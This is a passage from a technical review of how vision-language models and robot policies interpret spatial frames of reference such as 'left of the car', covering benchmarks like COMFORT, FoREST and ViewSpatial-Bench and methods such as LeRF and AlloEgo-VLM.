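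Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, using machine-translated questions that named no viewpoint. In nearly all of them, its answers fitted the relative frame better than the intrinsic one. It also used reflection, the English convention, in languages with a different convention. In Tamil, whose speakers prefer rotation, its error was 40 for reflection and 55 for rotation. In Hausa, whose speakers prefer translation, its error was 41 for reflection and 53 for translation. If a Hausa speaker asked for a cup "in front of the ball", meaning on the far side, GPT-4o would probably look on the near side.

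The results for other languages are rougher than the English ones because they are based on only four positions per scene. Hausa speakers can also use "front" in the English way, though they tend not to.

### Recognising the frame in a sentence

FoREST, a benchmark by Premsri and Kordjamshidi, tests language models on written descriptions without pictures. One task is to name the frame a sentence uses, which is the part of frame selection that depends on language alone.

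Its four classes separate descriptions by whether they are relative or intrinsic and by whether the target object is outside the reference object (external) or inside it (internal). "The cat is to the right of the car" could describe a cat on the pavement or in the right-hand seat, and "right" could be the observer's or the car's. The reference object determines which classes are possible.

| Reference object | Has a front | Can contain the target | Possible classes |
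|---|---|---|---|
| cow | yes | no | external relative, external intrinsic |
| box | no | yes | external relative, internal relative |
| car | yes | yes | all four |
| pen | no | no | external relative |

The ambiguous split has 1,528 sentences that give no further information. The clear split has 2,824 sentences, most of which include an added phrase such as "from the car's perspective" or "inside" so that only one class fits. Sentences about objects like the pen appear in both splits because they already fit only one class.

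The next table shows how often four models named a correct class when they had no worked examples to follow.

| Model | Clear, external relative | Clear, external intrinsic | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 94% | 36% | 94% |
| Llama3-70B | 74% | 10% | 84% |
| Qwen2-72B | 63% | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 99% | 74% |

For ambiguous sentences, any class that fits counts as correct. "External relative" fits every sentence, so Gemma2-9B scores well by choosing it most of the time. GPT-4o leans towards "external intrinsic", which is wrong for a box or a pen. A robot would also need to know which of the possible frames the speaker meant, but the scores can't measure this because the sentences have no speaker.

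GPT-4o's preference here is the opposite of the one it showed in COMFORT, where it took the camera's viewpoint. This suggests that a model's default frame in text poorly predicts its default with a camera. However, the two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and labelling a sentence is a different task from judging a picture.

FoREST also tests whether models can convert directions from one viewpoint to another. In a typical item, a cat is to the right of a dog from the camera's perspective, the dog faces the camera, and the model must say where the cat is from the dog's perspective. The answer is the dog's left. GPT-4o got 47% of such questions right, and 53% with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. On questions that went from the object's viewpoint to the camera's, step-by-step reasoning raised its score from 45% to 76%. When the description and the question used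 the same viewpoint, so the model could repeat the direction word, it scored 80% or more even without examples.

Repeating the word could also explain how GPT-4o handled ambiguous sentences. It treated descriptions involving a cow or similar animal as camera-based 84% of the time when asked about the camera's view, and as animal-based 78% of the time when asked about the animal's view. In both cases, it usually appeared to assume the frame that let it copy the answer from the sentence.

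### Descriptions written for a partner

Researchers wrote the sentences in COMFORT and FoREST from templates. For *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) collected 2,970 descriptions that people wrote for a partner with a different view. The speaker and listener stood in different places in a 3D scan of a room containing three balls. The speaker saw the target ball in blue and described its location to the listener, who saw all three balls in red and had to pick the target.

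The speakers could use any viewpoint, so listeners had to work out which one the speaker had used and translate the description into their own. The correct answer was the ball the speaker meant. Human listeners chose it 87.6% of the time. The best model, Ferret, did so 69.2% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When GPT-4o was the speaker, people understood 64.9% of its descriptions.

The gap between human and model listeners depended on who wrote the description. Ferret and people both scored about 65% on descriptions by GPT-4o, but Ferret scored 18 points lower than people on descriptions by people. Human speakers more often used themselves or the listener as reference points, with phrases such as "on your left", while models mostly located the ball by other objects. The models may therefore have failed to follow viewpoint phrases. Tang and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy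 separately for those phrases, so other features of human writing could also be responsible for the gap.

The listener could see the speaker in only 26% of the scenes. In the rest, the listener would have had to guess where the speaker was standing to follow a phrase like "on my left". Human listeners could not see the speaker in those scenes either, and still did far better than the models.

### What newer models can do

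*ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,700 multiple-choice questions about photographs and indoor scans. About half use the camera's viewpoint, and the rest use a viewpoint within the scene, usually that of a person in the picture. Each question states its viewpoint, so the benchmark measures how well models reason from a given viewpoint, not which one they assume by default. GPT-4o scored 35% overall, not far above the 26% expected from guessing.

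The abstract says that models do worse from a human viewpoint, but in the results they averaged 35.7% from a person's viewpoint and 33.2% from the camera's. These figures are not good evidence about a camera bias, because the camera and person tasks use different pictures and ask different things. One camera-based task asks which way a person is facing, and GPT-4o answered only 20% of those questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

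Newer models have improved on part of this benchmark. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on two of the benchmark's person-based tasks and on questions from another benchmark, OmniSpatial. Those questions also name their viewpoint. The GPT-4o figures below come from the original study.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViewSpatial-Bench: where something is from a person's viewpoint | 41% | 77% | 60% |
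| ViewSpatial-Bench: which way a person is looking, relative to their own body | 43% | 45% | 52% |
| OmniSpatial: camera's viewpoint | – | 81% | 84% |
| OmniSpatial: viewpoint of a person or object in the scene | – | 56% | 48% |
| OmniSpatial: viewpoint of an imagined observer | – | 53% | 46% |

The jump from 41% to 77% matters most for a robot, because understanding "my left" requires computing where something is from another person's viewpoint. But both newer models still score about 25 to 40 points lower on OmniSpatial when the question uses a viewpoint other than the camera's. Each viewpoint has its own set of questions, so some of that gap may come from harder questions.

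A fairer comparison keeps the pictures fixed and changes only the frame of reference. *FrameEvidence* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions in Chinese about two to four pictures of the same scene. The questions come in groups of three, which ask for the same direction using the camera's axes, a named object's axes and the scene's own axes. At least two of the three correct answers differ, so a model can't get all three right by repeating one answer.

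GPT-5.6 got all three answers right in at most 5 of 48 groups, and Claude Fable 5.1 in at most 3. Guessing would average about 0.75 groups. Most of the smaller open models got none. One person scored 98% on a sample of the benchmark's questions, but Luo and colleagues don't report the sample's size.

The models failed in different ways. Luo and colleagues looked at 144 pairs of questions whose correct answers differed because the viewpoint changed. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, gave the same direction both times in 115 pairs, as if the viewpoint had not changed. GPT-5.6 usually reacted to the named viewpoint, changing its answer in 94 pairs, but it often computed the wrong direction and got both directions right in only 27.

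These scores probably understate what the two large models can do. Luo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 at low reasoning effort and limited Claude Fable 5.1 to 32 tokens, enough for only a few words. The questions also require a model to combine several pictures, which is hard in itself. GPT-5.6 changed 47% of its answers between two runs of the same test, so small differences between scores mean little. Neither model is its developer's latest.

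Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Contextual Observer Grounding*, tested whether models can infer where a speaker was standing. A model receives up to 30 pictures of a simulated house and a sentence such as "While replacing the bulb, I spotted the book to the left of the bed." It must work out that the speaker was at the floor lamp, choose a picture and mark where the book should be. In a second version of the task, the sentence names the floor lamp. In a third, the model receives a picture taken from the speaker's position and only has to find the place to the left of the bed.

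GPT-5.4's average error was 0.315 of the picture's width when it had to infer the speaker's position, 0.311 when the sentence named the lamp, and 0.189 when it was given the speaker's view. For every model, naming the object changed the error by 0.012 or less. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in reconstructing the view and computing the direction. Giving the model the speaker's view also spares it from searching through 30 pictures, so the viewpoint doesn't account for all of the improvement. Because "left" always means the speaker's left, the test covers whether models can work out where the speaker is, but not whose left the speaker means.

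The following table sorts the tests by the ability they measure.

| Test | Is the viewpoint given? | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|
| COMFORT, no viewpoint named | no | selection, but only the model's preference |
| COMFORT, viewpoint named | yes | transformation |
| FoREST, naming the frame | in the clear split only | selection, from text alone |
| FoREST, questions about clear sentences | yes | transformation, from text alone |
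| Tang and colleagues | only if the speaker states it | both |
| ViewSpatial-Bench, OmniSpatial, FrameEvidence | yes | transformation |
| Shirasaka and colleagues | always the speaker's, but their position may be unstated | finding the speaker, then transformation |

Only Tang and colleagues compare the frame a model chooses with the one a person meant, and they tested models from 2024 or earlier. The scores for newer models measure how well they follow a stated frame, such as "my left", not which frame they assume when an instruction says only "left of the car".

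### Why the camera's viewpoint?

The usual explanation is training data. Lee and colleagues suggest that people tend to describe a picture on a screen from their own viewpoint, so the captions used to train models are written from that viewpoint too. Chen and colleagues, who built AlloEgo-VLM as a remedy, say models get too little training on frames of reference and on which way objects face.

A vision-language model could learn to assume the camera's viewpoint even if its training captions are inconsistent. One caption might use "left" for the left of the picture, and another for the left of a man who faces the camera, which is the opposite side. If captions rarely specify which is meant, the model gets conflicting examples. But the left of the picture is always in the same place, whereas the man's left depends on which way he is facing, so the camera's viewpoint would be the easiest pattern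 to learn.

Some of the results fit this account. A picture shows left and right directly as horizontal position, but a model has to infer depth to judge front and back. GPT-4o's preference for the camera's viewpoint was clearer for "left" and "right" than for "in front of" and "behind". The preference also disappeared when GPT-4o labelled sentences without pictures.

In *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues (2026) review datasets built to improve spatial reasoning and find that the observer's viewpoint is the most common frame. But developers use these datasets to refine models that have already learned from web captions, so the finding can't show how the bias began.

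If missing data causes the problem, adding data should fix it. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on about 43,000 questions of the kinds in ViewSpatial-Bench, and its score on the benchmark rose from 36% to 82%. The gain was nearly as large for the camera's viewpoint (40% to 85%) as for a person's (32% to 79%), so the model seems to have lacked practice with directions in general, not just with other people's viewpoints. The same procedure generated most of the training and test questions, so the gain overstates how much the model would improve on other tests. On 50 separate scenes, its score rose only from 22% to 34%.

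Tang and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with much less data, by training LLaVA-1.5 as a speaker on listeners' choices in 200 scenes. Afterwards, people understood 69.3% of its descriptions, up from 58.9%, and the share that referred to the listener's perspective rose from 3% to 21%. The model could evidently refer to that perspective already but seldom did, as one would expect if its original training data had rarely required it.

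Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their 576 practice questions. Its overall accuracy rose from 29% to 35%, but it still didn't get all three viewpoints right in any of the 48 groups. This was a small amount of training, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation. It does show that a model can score better on single questions without learning to switch viewpoints.

Models may also fall back on the camera's viewpoint because they can't tell which way things face. Xiao and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to mark a person's front, left and up directions on a picture. It got all three within 15 degrees of the truth in only 1% of cases, compared with 19% for a program built to estimate orientation. But this can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o got only about half of FoREST's questions right even when they stated in words which way the dog faced.

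The training-data explanation can also fit opposite results. Lee and colleagues use it to explain why models favour the camera's viewpoint, while Li and colleagues, who found slightly higher scores from a person's viewpoint, suggest that web pictures may favour third-person viewpoints. A direct test would count how often captions use each frame, train models on different mixtures, and see whether their defaults change, but none of these studies does this. Mallahnezhad and colleagues add that evidence for the importance of spatial data doesn't rule out other causes, such as a model's architecture or training objective.

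## Methods that make the frame explicit

Extra practice questions can raise a model's score without teaching it to switch viewpoints. Some researchers have therefore tried to give the model the frame explicitly, as coordinates, arrows drawn on the picture, a reworded request or a label on each training question. These methods mostly improve frame transformation. But each method needs a frame before it can transform anything, and several developers say their method also resolves the ambiguity about which frame to use.

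### Rebuilding the scene in 3D

Allocentric Perceiver, by Wang and colleagues, adds geometry software to an existing VLM without retraining it. It works in five steps:

1. The VLM lists the objects in the question, and a detector looks for them in the picture. If a long description such as "light-colored wooden picnic table" turns up too few candidates, the program shortens it to "picnic table" and then checks which table best fits the full description.
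2. A depth model estimates how far away each part of the picture is. This turns every object into a cloud of points in 3D, and the centre of the cloud serves as the object's position.
3. The program works out which way the reference object faces. For a person, it uses software that estimates head direction. For anything else, it asks the VLM in several different ways and takes a vote. If the question describes someone standing at the table and facing the door, the program uses the line from the table to the door.
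4. The program puts the origin at the reference object, with axes pointing to that object's right, down and forward, and recalculates every position along them.
5. The VLM receives the new coordinates as text and answers from the numbers, without seeing the picture.

Step 4 uses coordinates seen from above. If the reference object is at o, with its right in direction r and its front in direction f, an object at p has the coordinates x = (p − o) · r and z = (p − o) · f. The toy car is at (0, 0), with r = (0, −1) and f = (1, 0), so a cup at (0, 1) has x = −1 and z = 0. The negative x means the cup is on the car's own left.

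Determining what is to the left of the car from the person's perspective takes an extra step because this method takes the origin and the axes from the same object. In the person's frame, a cup behind the rear bumper is at x = −1, z = 1, and the car is at x = 0, z = 1. The VLM has to compare these positions to determine that the cup is to the left of the car.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ViewSpatial-Bench and on 3DSRBench, another multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives average accuracy without and with the method.

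| Model | Viewpoint of a person or object | Camera's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33% → 41% | 52% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36% → 47% | 55% → 62% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 40% → 50% | 59% → 63% |
| GPT-4o | 40% → 51% | 52% → 61% |

Guessing would score about 34% on the first group, so the smallest model did no better than chance without the method. The largest gains came on two-choice questions about an object's left. Without the method, the four models scored between 35% and 45% on these, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they often gave the camera's left instead. With it, they scored between 51% and 67%.

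Even the best combination got about half of the questions in the first group wrong. The arithmetic in step 4 is exact, so the remaining mistakes must come from elsewhere, for instance from a wrong estimate of which way something faces.

Wang and colleagues argue that the picture misleads the model because it shows the camera's left so directly. When they withheld the pictures in ViewSpatial-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 14.8 percentage points on camera questions but gained 1.1 on the others. A simpler explanation is that the model got almost nothing useful from the pictures on the other questions, so removing them had little effect. Restoring the picture in step 5 also changed average accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

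The method chooses its frame before this geometry begins, in a sorting step that labels the question as one about an object's properties, positions from the camera's viewpoint, or positions from the viewpoint of something in the scene. Its instructions tell the model to assume the camera's viewpoint if the question doesn't specify one. "Left of the car" would therefore mean the robot's left, as long as the camera faces the same way as the robot.

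This rule fits poorly with the paper's own examples. Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with "Is the bag behind the man?" and answer it in the man's frame. But the question names no viewpoint, so the written rule would assign it to the camera's frame. The prompt in step 1 causes a separate problem for their opening example, in which a bartender asks for the beer "on my right". It instructs the VLM to leave out pronouns such as "I" and "you" when listing the objects to find, so the VLM would list the beer but omit the bartender, whose position and direction the program needs.

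### Drawing the axes on the picture

LeRF, by Xiao and colleagues, trains the VLM to find the axes and then shows it those axes as arrows. The VLM first determines whether the question needs a viewpoint other than the camera's. If not, it outputs a fixed signal and answers from the original picture.

If another viewpoint is needed, the model names the relevant person or object and gives four points on the picture, for the origin and the tips of three arrows. A small drawing program then adds the arrows, red for front, green for left and blue for up. If an arrow would be too short to see because it points almost straight at the camera or away from it, the program can draw a symbol instead. The program then hides the coordinates so that the model has to read the directions off the picture. For an imagined observer, such as someone standing in front of the fridge, the arrows go where that observer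 would stand.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to place the arrows by training on pictures of people and objects whose true orientation is known. About a fifth of these examples need no arrows, to teach the model when to leave them out. In the second stage, it trains on about 8,000 questions and receives a reward whenever its final answer is right.

| Questions | Qwen3.5-9B | With LeRF |
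|---|---|---|
| OmniSpatial: camera's viewpoint | 80% | 74% |
| OmniSpatial: viewpoint of a person or object in the scene | 47% | 54% |
| OmniSpatial: viewpoint of an imagined observer | 45% | 56% |
| ViewSpatial-Bench: where something is from a person's viewpoint | 66% | 74% |

The model also became much better at judging orientation. After training, it placed all three of a person's arrows within 15 degrees of their true directions 43% of the time, up from 1%.

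The drop in performance on camera questions matters for a robot that gets many of them. Misplaced arrows can't explain much of the drop, because the model drew arrows for only 3% of those questions. The training itself seems to have reduced some of the model's earlier skill.

The arrows contribute less to the gains than the method's design suggests. When Xiao and colleagues rotated the drawn arrows by 90 degrees, overall accuracy on OmniSpatial fell from 58% to 54%. A model that relied on the arrows alone should have lost far more. A version trained the same way but without drawn arrows scored 57%. The arrows helped more on questions involving an imagined observer, where accuracy was 56% with them and 49% without, perhaps because the picture contains no body whose direction the model could check.

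LeRF was also faster than some alternatives, averaging 52 seconds per question, compared with 77 for the untrained model and 368 for APC, an earlier method that rebuilds the scene in 3D with several separate programs. Even 52 seconds is a long time to wait for a robot to act on a simple instruction. In this test, APC also reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 47% to 28% on questions about the viewpoint of a person or object in the scene, so recovering 3D positions doesn't guarantee an improvement.

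The trained model drew arrows for 3% of camera questions and for more than 84% of the others. This looks like frame selection, but the wording of the training questions already indicates whether to draw. Of the 20 templates that Xiao and colleagues list for the first stage, those that call for arrows contain phrases such as "from the perspective of" or ask which way something faces. The rest either mention the camera, the photographer or the picture, or ask something that doesn't depend on a viewpoint, such as how many objects there are. None of the 20 asks what is to the left of an object without specifying whose left.

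The model's instructions don't settle that case either. They call for arrows when the correct interpretation "depends on the perspective or orientation of a particular reference entity", but a listener who hears "left of the car" doesn't know whether the interpretation depends on the car's orientation.

### Rewriting the request

A third method converts the words but not the picture. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (Xie, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest based on RoboSpatial-Home. This benchmark, from *ROBOSPATIAL* (Song, Blukis and colleagues, 2024), has 350 questions about photographs of indoor scenes. Some ask the model to mark empty space in a given direction, such as to the right of a chair, which is close to what a robot must do to put down a cup.

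The entry uses RoboBrain2.5, a VLM trained for robot tasks, which tends to answer from the camera's viewpoint. Xie and colleagues first explained in the prompt how an object's directions map onto the camera's and asked the model to convert between them itself, but it didn't follow the instruction reliably.

They then split the conversion into steps. A small language model identifies the reference object, and RoboBrain2.5 determines which way it faces. The program finds the matching direction from the camera's viewpoint in a fixed lookup table and rewrites the request. For a chair that faces the camera, "right of the chair" becomes "left of the chair". The toy car faces left when seen from the robot's side of the table, so its own left side is nearest the robot. "Left of the car" would therefore become "in front of the car", which is correct only if the model that receives the rewritten request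 takes "in front of" to mean the near side.

RoboBrain2.5 answers both the original request and the rewritten one, and the program merges the two answers. In the final setup, this raised accuracy on the empty-space questions from 68.8% to 70.5%. With other prompts, the gain reached 3.3 points. The reported percentages imply that there were 122 such questions, so the method added two to four correct answers. A prompting change that made the model reason before answering contributed much more to the entry's overall score of 80.9%. It raised accuracy on questions about whether an object would fit in a space from 40% to 84%.

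Merging also avoids choosing between frames, because the program keeps both the answer from the camera's viewpoint and the answer from the object's. That may work when a model can mark several points, but a robot placing one cup has to pick one point. Xie and colleagues don't explain how they merge the answers or report how often the two differed.

### Training on labelled frames

A model could also learn from examples labeled with their frame of reference. Song and colleagues built the RoboSpatial dataset for this purpose, with about three million spatial relations in a million images of rooms and tabletops. The source data include a 3D box around each object and the direction the object faces, so a program can compute every relation in the camera's frame, the object's frame and a world frame. The world frame uses the scene's own coordinates and matters most for "above" and "below". Each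 question comes from a template that ends with the name of its frame.

Accuracy on new tabletop scenes, before and after training, was as follows.

| Model | Camera's frame | Object's frame | World frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 36% → 68% | 29% → 55% | 23% → 59% |
| RoboPoint | 46% → 77% | 31% → 63% | 38% → 71% |
| GPT-4o, not trained on the data | 63% | 31% | 64% |

Training helped in every frame, but afterwards both models scored lowest in the object's frame. All these questions name the frame, so the scores measure how well the models transform between frames.

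RoboSpatial-Home goes further by leaving the frame out of its questions. Song and colleagues wanted to see whether a model would choose the frame the questioner intended, and they report that trained models often do. After training, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about how two objects are arranged rose from 68% to 79%. But they don't separate the questions by intended frame, so the model may only have become better at judging directions. The training also included no examples of choosing a frame, since every template stated one. If the models did learn to choose, they could do so only from the photograph and the wording. They could learn that people usually mean near the bonnet when they say "in front of the car", but not that a particular person means something else.

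Song and colleagues also connected the models to a robot arm. The model marked a point in the camera image, and separate software moved the arm there. After training, LLaVA-NeXT's success rate rose from 24% to 53%, while RoboPoint's rose only from 45% to 46%. When told to place something "in front of the pony", the trained LLaVA-NeXT chose a spot in the direction of the toy pony's head. A point two pixels off could put the object 5 to 10 centimetres from the right place.

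### AlloEgo-VLM and the ambiguous request

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing what a model does with an unstated frame. They asked five VLMs questions that named no viewpoint and checked whether the answers named one. Depending on the model, 94.6% to 100% of the answers did not. The figure for GPT-4o was 99.3%.

Chen and colleagues also report how often answers that named a frame were correct, with results from 50% to 100%. These figures mean very little because so few answers named a frame. The percentages imply that GPT-4o named a frame in three of about 405 answers and got two of those right. Gemma 3 scored 100% on a single answer. More usefully, the results show that the models' answers almost never included a warning that another reading was possible. An answer such as "the plant is to the left of the sofa" leaves the frame ambiguous.

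One method trains the model to give both readings of a spatial relation every time. Each training example pairs a picture and an ordinary question, such as "Where is the plant?", with an answer in a fixed format. The answer describes the scene, gives the direction each object faces, and then gives the relation, first as it appears in the image and then from the reference object's perspective. GPT-4o wrote the first drafts, other programs corrected the positions and depths, and people corrected the facing directions. The training set grew from 500 examples to about 4,000 as the partly trained model wrote new ones for people to check.

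GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 test questions out of 10 for how closely they matched the reference answers. For the object's viewpoint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 2.7 when the prompt gave only the format, 4.2 with detailed instructions and 6.3 after training. GPT-4o itself scored 5.9 with the detailed instructions. Qwen's training included thousands of answers in the same style as the reference answers, which probably helped it match them.

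Chen and colleagues then tested the model on a simulated robot that had to find things in an office and a hospital. Given "find the plant right of the sofa", the robot drives to the sofa and looks around. A detector marks each plant with a red box, and the VLM describes where the marked plant is. The program compares these descriptions with the request and sends the robot to the plant whose description fits best. A trial succeeds if the robot picks the correct object and gets within 1.5 metres of it.

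The robot did ten trials in each of six cases. The table shows successes out of ten for requests that didn't specify a viewpoint. Both baselines used the same VLM without the extra training, one prompted with only the answer format and the other with detailed instructions.

| Reference object | Format only | Detailed instructions | AlloEgo-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| table, no front | 10 | 10 | 10 |
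| sofa facing the robot | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| chair facing the robot | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| chair facing left | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| person facing the robot | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| wheelchair facing away | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **All cases** | **57%** | **52%** | **78%** |

AlloEgo-VLM's lead comes entirely from the sofa and the chair that faced the robot. It succeeded in all 20 of those trials, while the two baselines succeeded in two and three. In the other three cases where the object had a front, AlloEgo-VLM succeeded in 17 of 30 trials, while the baselines succeeded in 22 and 18.

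The wheelchair is the most worrying case. It faced away from the robot, so its left and right matched the robot's and either frame gave the same answer. AlloEgo-VLM still failed half the time, apparently because it couldn't always detect which way the wheelchair faced. Trying to convert between viewpoints caused errors that a robot using its own left and right would have avoided. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures with the sideways chair to the view, in which the chair's left and right sides are hard to tell apart, but that doesn't explain why the simplest baseline succeeded ten times out of ten with the same view.

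### What counted as correct

In these trials, Chen and colleagues accepted only one answer to an "ambiguous" request if the reference object had a front. They label such requests "implicit allocentric", so "right of the sofa" had to mean the sofa's own right. They accepted either reading only for the table.

The baselines' results with the sofa show how much this rule matters. When the request included "from your perspective", one baseline found the right object in nine of ten trials and the other in all ten. Without that phrase, the first never succeeded and the second succeeded once. They probably used the robot's viewpoint in both conditions, which counted as correct only when the request included the phrase. If the person had been standing beside the robot and had meant their own right, the baselines would probably have scored nearly perfectly on the shorter request, and AlloEgo-VLM would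 have scored zero.

AlloEgo-VLM's 78% therefore shows that the system followed a convention, not that it worked out what a speaker meant. It also isn't clear which step applies the convention. When a sofa faces the robot with a plant on either side, the model describes one plant as on the left in the image and on the sofa's right, and the other the opposite way. Both descriptions contain "right", so the step that compares them with the request must give priority to the sofa's viewpoint. Chen and colleagues say only that this step picks the best match. A separate classifier, which they report as 100% accurate, decides whether a question is about directions but does not choose the frame.

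The convention is to always use an object's own front when it has one. This may suit many English speakers, but a program could follow the rule without learning anything about ambiguity.

### Which step chooses the frame?

Suppose each system hears "Put the cup to the left of the car", and its camera faces the same way as the robot.

| System | Where the cup would go | What decides this |
|---|---|---|
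| Allocentric Perceiver | in front of the bonnet | an instruction to assume the camera's viewpoint |
| LeRF | unclear | the model's judgement, trained on questions that state the viewpoint |
| Xie and colleagues' entry | both in front of the bonnet and on the robot's side | nothing, because the program keeps both answers |
| Models trained on RoboSpatial | unclear | whatever the model associates with the object and the wording |
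| AlloEgo-VLM | on the robot's side | a preference for the object's own viewpoint |

None of these systems has a step that would lead it to put the cup behind the rear bumper, to the person's left. They take a picture and a sentence as input, and they don't account for where the speaker is, whose left the speaker meant last time, or whether the speaker is pointing. Some can use the viewpoint of a person in the picture, but only when the sentence calls for it, and they treat that person like any other object with a front.

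Most of these methods therefore improve transformation but assume selection is already done. The benchmarks encourage this, because a multiple-choice question needs one correct answer, and the easiest way to guarantee one is to state the frame or fix a convention. To test selection, researchers would have to keep the scene and the sentence the same, change the speaker's position or habits, and let the correct answer change accordingly. Chen and colleagues varied the robot's starting position, but their study did not include a speaker.

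The test by Shirasaka and colleagues requires evidence about where the speaker is, but not about whose left the speaker meant. They found that models located targets better when the reasoning from the observer's viewpoint was broken into explicit steps. Making the frame explicit therefore seems to help with a speaker's viewpoint too, once the model has identified that viewpoint as the one to use.

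A robot could also use this geometry to check whether it needs to choose a frame. Allocentric Perceiver's steps work for any body whose position and direction the program can estimate, including the person across the table and the robot itself, so the robot could compute the cup's place under all three readings and compare them. With the wheelchair that faced away, the robot's frame, the wheelchair's frame and that of a speaker standing beside the robot would all have given the same side. With the toy car, the three readings give three different sides, and the robot cannot work out from geometry alone which one the person wants.

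## What robot policies do with spatial instructions

In a VLA, a network built on a VLM turns the camera pictures, the instruction and the robot's joint positions into numbers that move the arm, with no separate step for this geometry. The open model OpenVLA writes each movement as tokens from its language vocabulary, while the newer π0.5 has a dedicated part that generates several movements at once. The policies in *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) produce 32 movements at a time and carry out 15 per second, so they look at the scene again about every two seconds.

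Policies of this kind learn by copying people, who steer the robot through a task. Someone labels each recording with a sentence, and training adjusts the network until its movements match the recorded ones. This process doesn't require a frame of reference. If every recording labelled "left of the bowl" ends with the cup on the same side of the bowl, the policy can learn to put the cup there without representing whose left it is.

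### Where the convention comes from

The policy's "left" therefore depends on what the people who labelled the recordings meant by it. *DROID* (2024), a large dataset behind several of the policies below, has one to three crowdsourced instructions per recording and footage from two outside cameras. It stores the gripper's position along the axes of the robot's base. A worker who watched the footage from one of these cameras could easily write "left" because the arm moved left in the picture, even though it moved to the robot's right. The data listed for each recording don't include whose viewpoint the instruction uses.

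Policies also learn from labels that vary little in wording. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru et al., 2026) found that many widely used datasets rely on repetitive, template-like commands. A VLA may also inherit its VLM's tendency to use the camera's viewpoint.

Some developers set the convention themselves. *Mind to Hand* (2025) uses a prompt that rewrites directions so that "left" means towards the left side of the image and "front" means towards the bottom. It calls the result robot-centric, which is correct only if the camera faces the same way as the robot. *Green-VLA* (2026) makes extra training data by mirroring recordings and swapping "left" and "right" in their labels. Mirroring exchanges left and right in every frame of reference, so the new label is correct whichever frame the original used, but the policy doesn't learn which frame that was.

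*MotorMind* (2026) prompts a general VLM to choose a robot's next move. The prompt explains that "left" in the goal means the left of a fixed outside camera's picture, while "left" in the answer means the robot's own left. It also warns that a target on the right of the picture may not require a move to the right. A VLA normally gets no such explanation and has to work this out from examples.

### How the camera can reverse left

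In the table example, the robot stands at (0, 1) and faces the person, so its left is the direction (1, 0), towards the car's bonnet. Left in the camera image depends on where the camera is.

| Camera | Left of the picture | What that is for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| on the robot's head | (1, 0), bonnet | its left |
| behind the person, facing the robot | (−1, 0), rear bumper | its right |
| beyond the bonnet, facing the car | (0, −1), person's side | straight ahead |

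If the camera is behind the person when the arm puts the cup by the car's bonnet, the cup appears on the right of the picture. A labeller would write "left of the car" when taking the robot's point of view, but "right of the car" when describing the picture. A policy given both labels would be trained on the same pictures and movements paired with opposite words.

Consistent labels don't fully determine what the policy learns either. If the camera faces the robot and never moves, "left means the robot's left" and "left means the right half of the picture" produce identical movements. The rules produce different movements only when somebody moves the camera. A wrist camera turns with the gripper, so the direction that appears as left in its picture can change during a single movement.

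*See like a Robot* (2026) addresses the camera problem by giving a VLA the positions of objects in the robot's coordinates. It also trains with external cameras in varied positions, including eight viewpoints in the real-robot experiments. This should make a policy less dependent on where the camera is, but the labels still determine whether "left" means the robot's left, the person's or the car's.

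### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a person says "Put the cup to the left of the car," meaning their own left, and the robot puts the cup by the bonnet, on the person's right. Like any model, it may have used its own left, or tried to use the person's and confused left with right. A robot policy may also have ignored the words and repeated what it learned to do at this table.

Two more trials would help distinguish these explanations. In one, the person says "right" instead of "left". In the other, they repeat the original instruction after the robot moves to their side of the table.

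| Cause of the mistake | The person says "right" | The robot stands beside the person |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the words | bonnet again | wherever training taught it to go |
| confuses left with right | rear bumper | bonnet |
| uses its own left | rear bumper | rear bumper, which is now correct |

Changing the spatial word in an instruction tests whether the policy responds to that word at all. It can't show whether an error comes from confusing the spatial relation or from using a frame of reference the speaker didn't intend. Telling these apart requires changing the viewpoints, but almost all of the current evidence comes from changing the words.

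### Following the scene instead of the words

Much of this evidence uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In its Spatial suite, the tasks differ only in the phrase that identifies which of two black bowls to pick up. In its Goal suite, the robot does different tasks in the same scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs on both suites, with and without the instruction.

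| Policy | Spatial, with words | Spatial, no words | Goal, with words | Goal, no words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98% | 83% | 98% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 99% | 68% | 98% | 10% |
| π0 | 97% | 28% | 96% | 3% |

OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, could achieve most of its success on the Spatial suite, which is meant to test spatial phrases, without using the instructions. It could usually pick the correct bowl from the layout alone. A high score on this suite is therefore weak evidence that a policy understands "left of".

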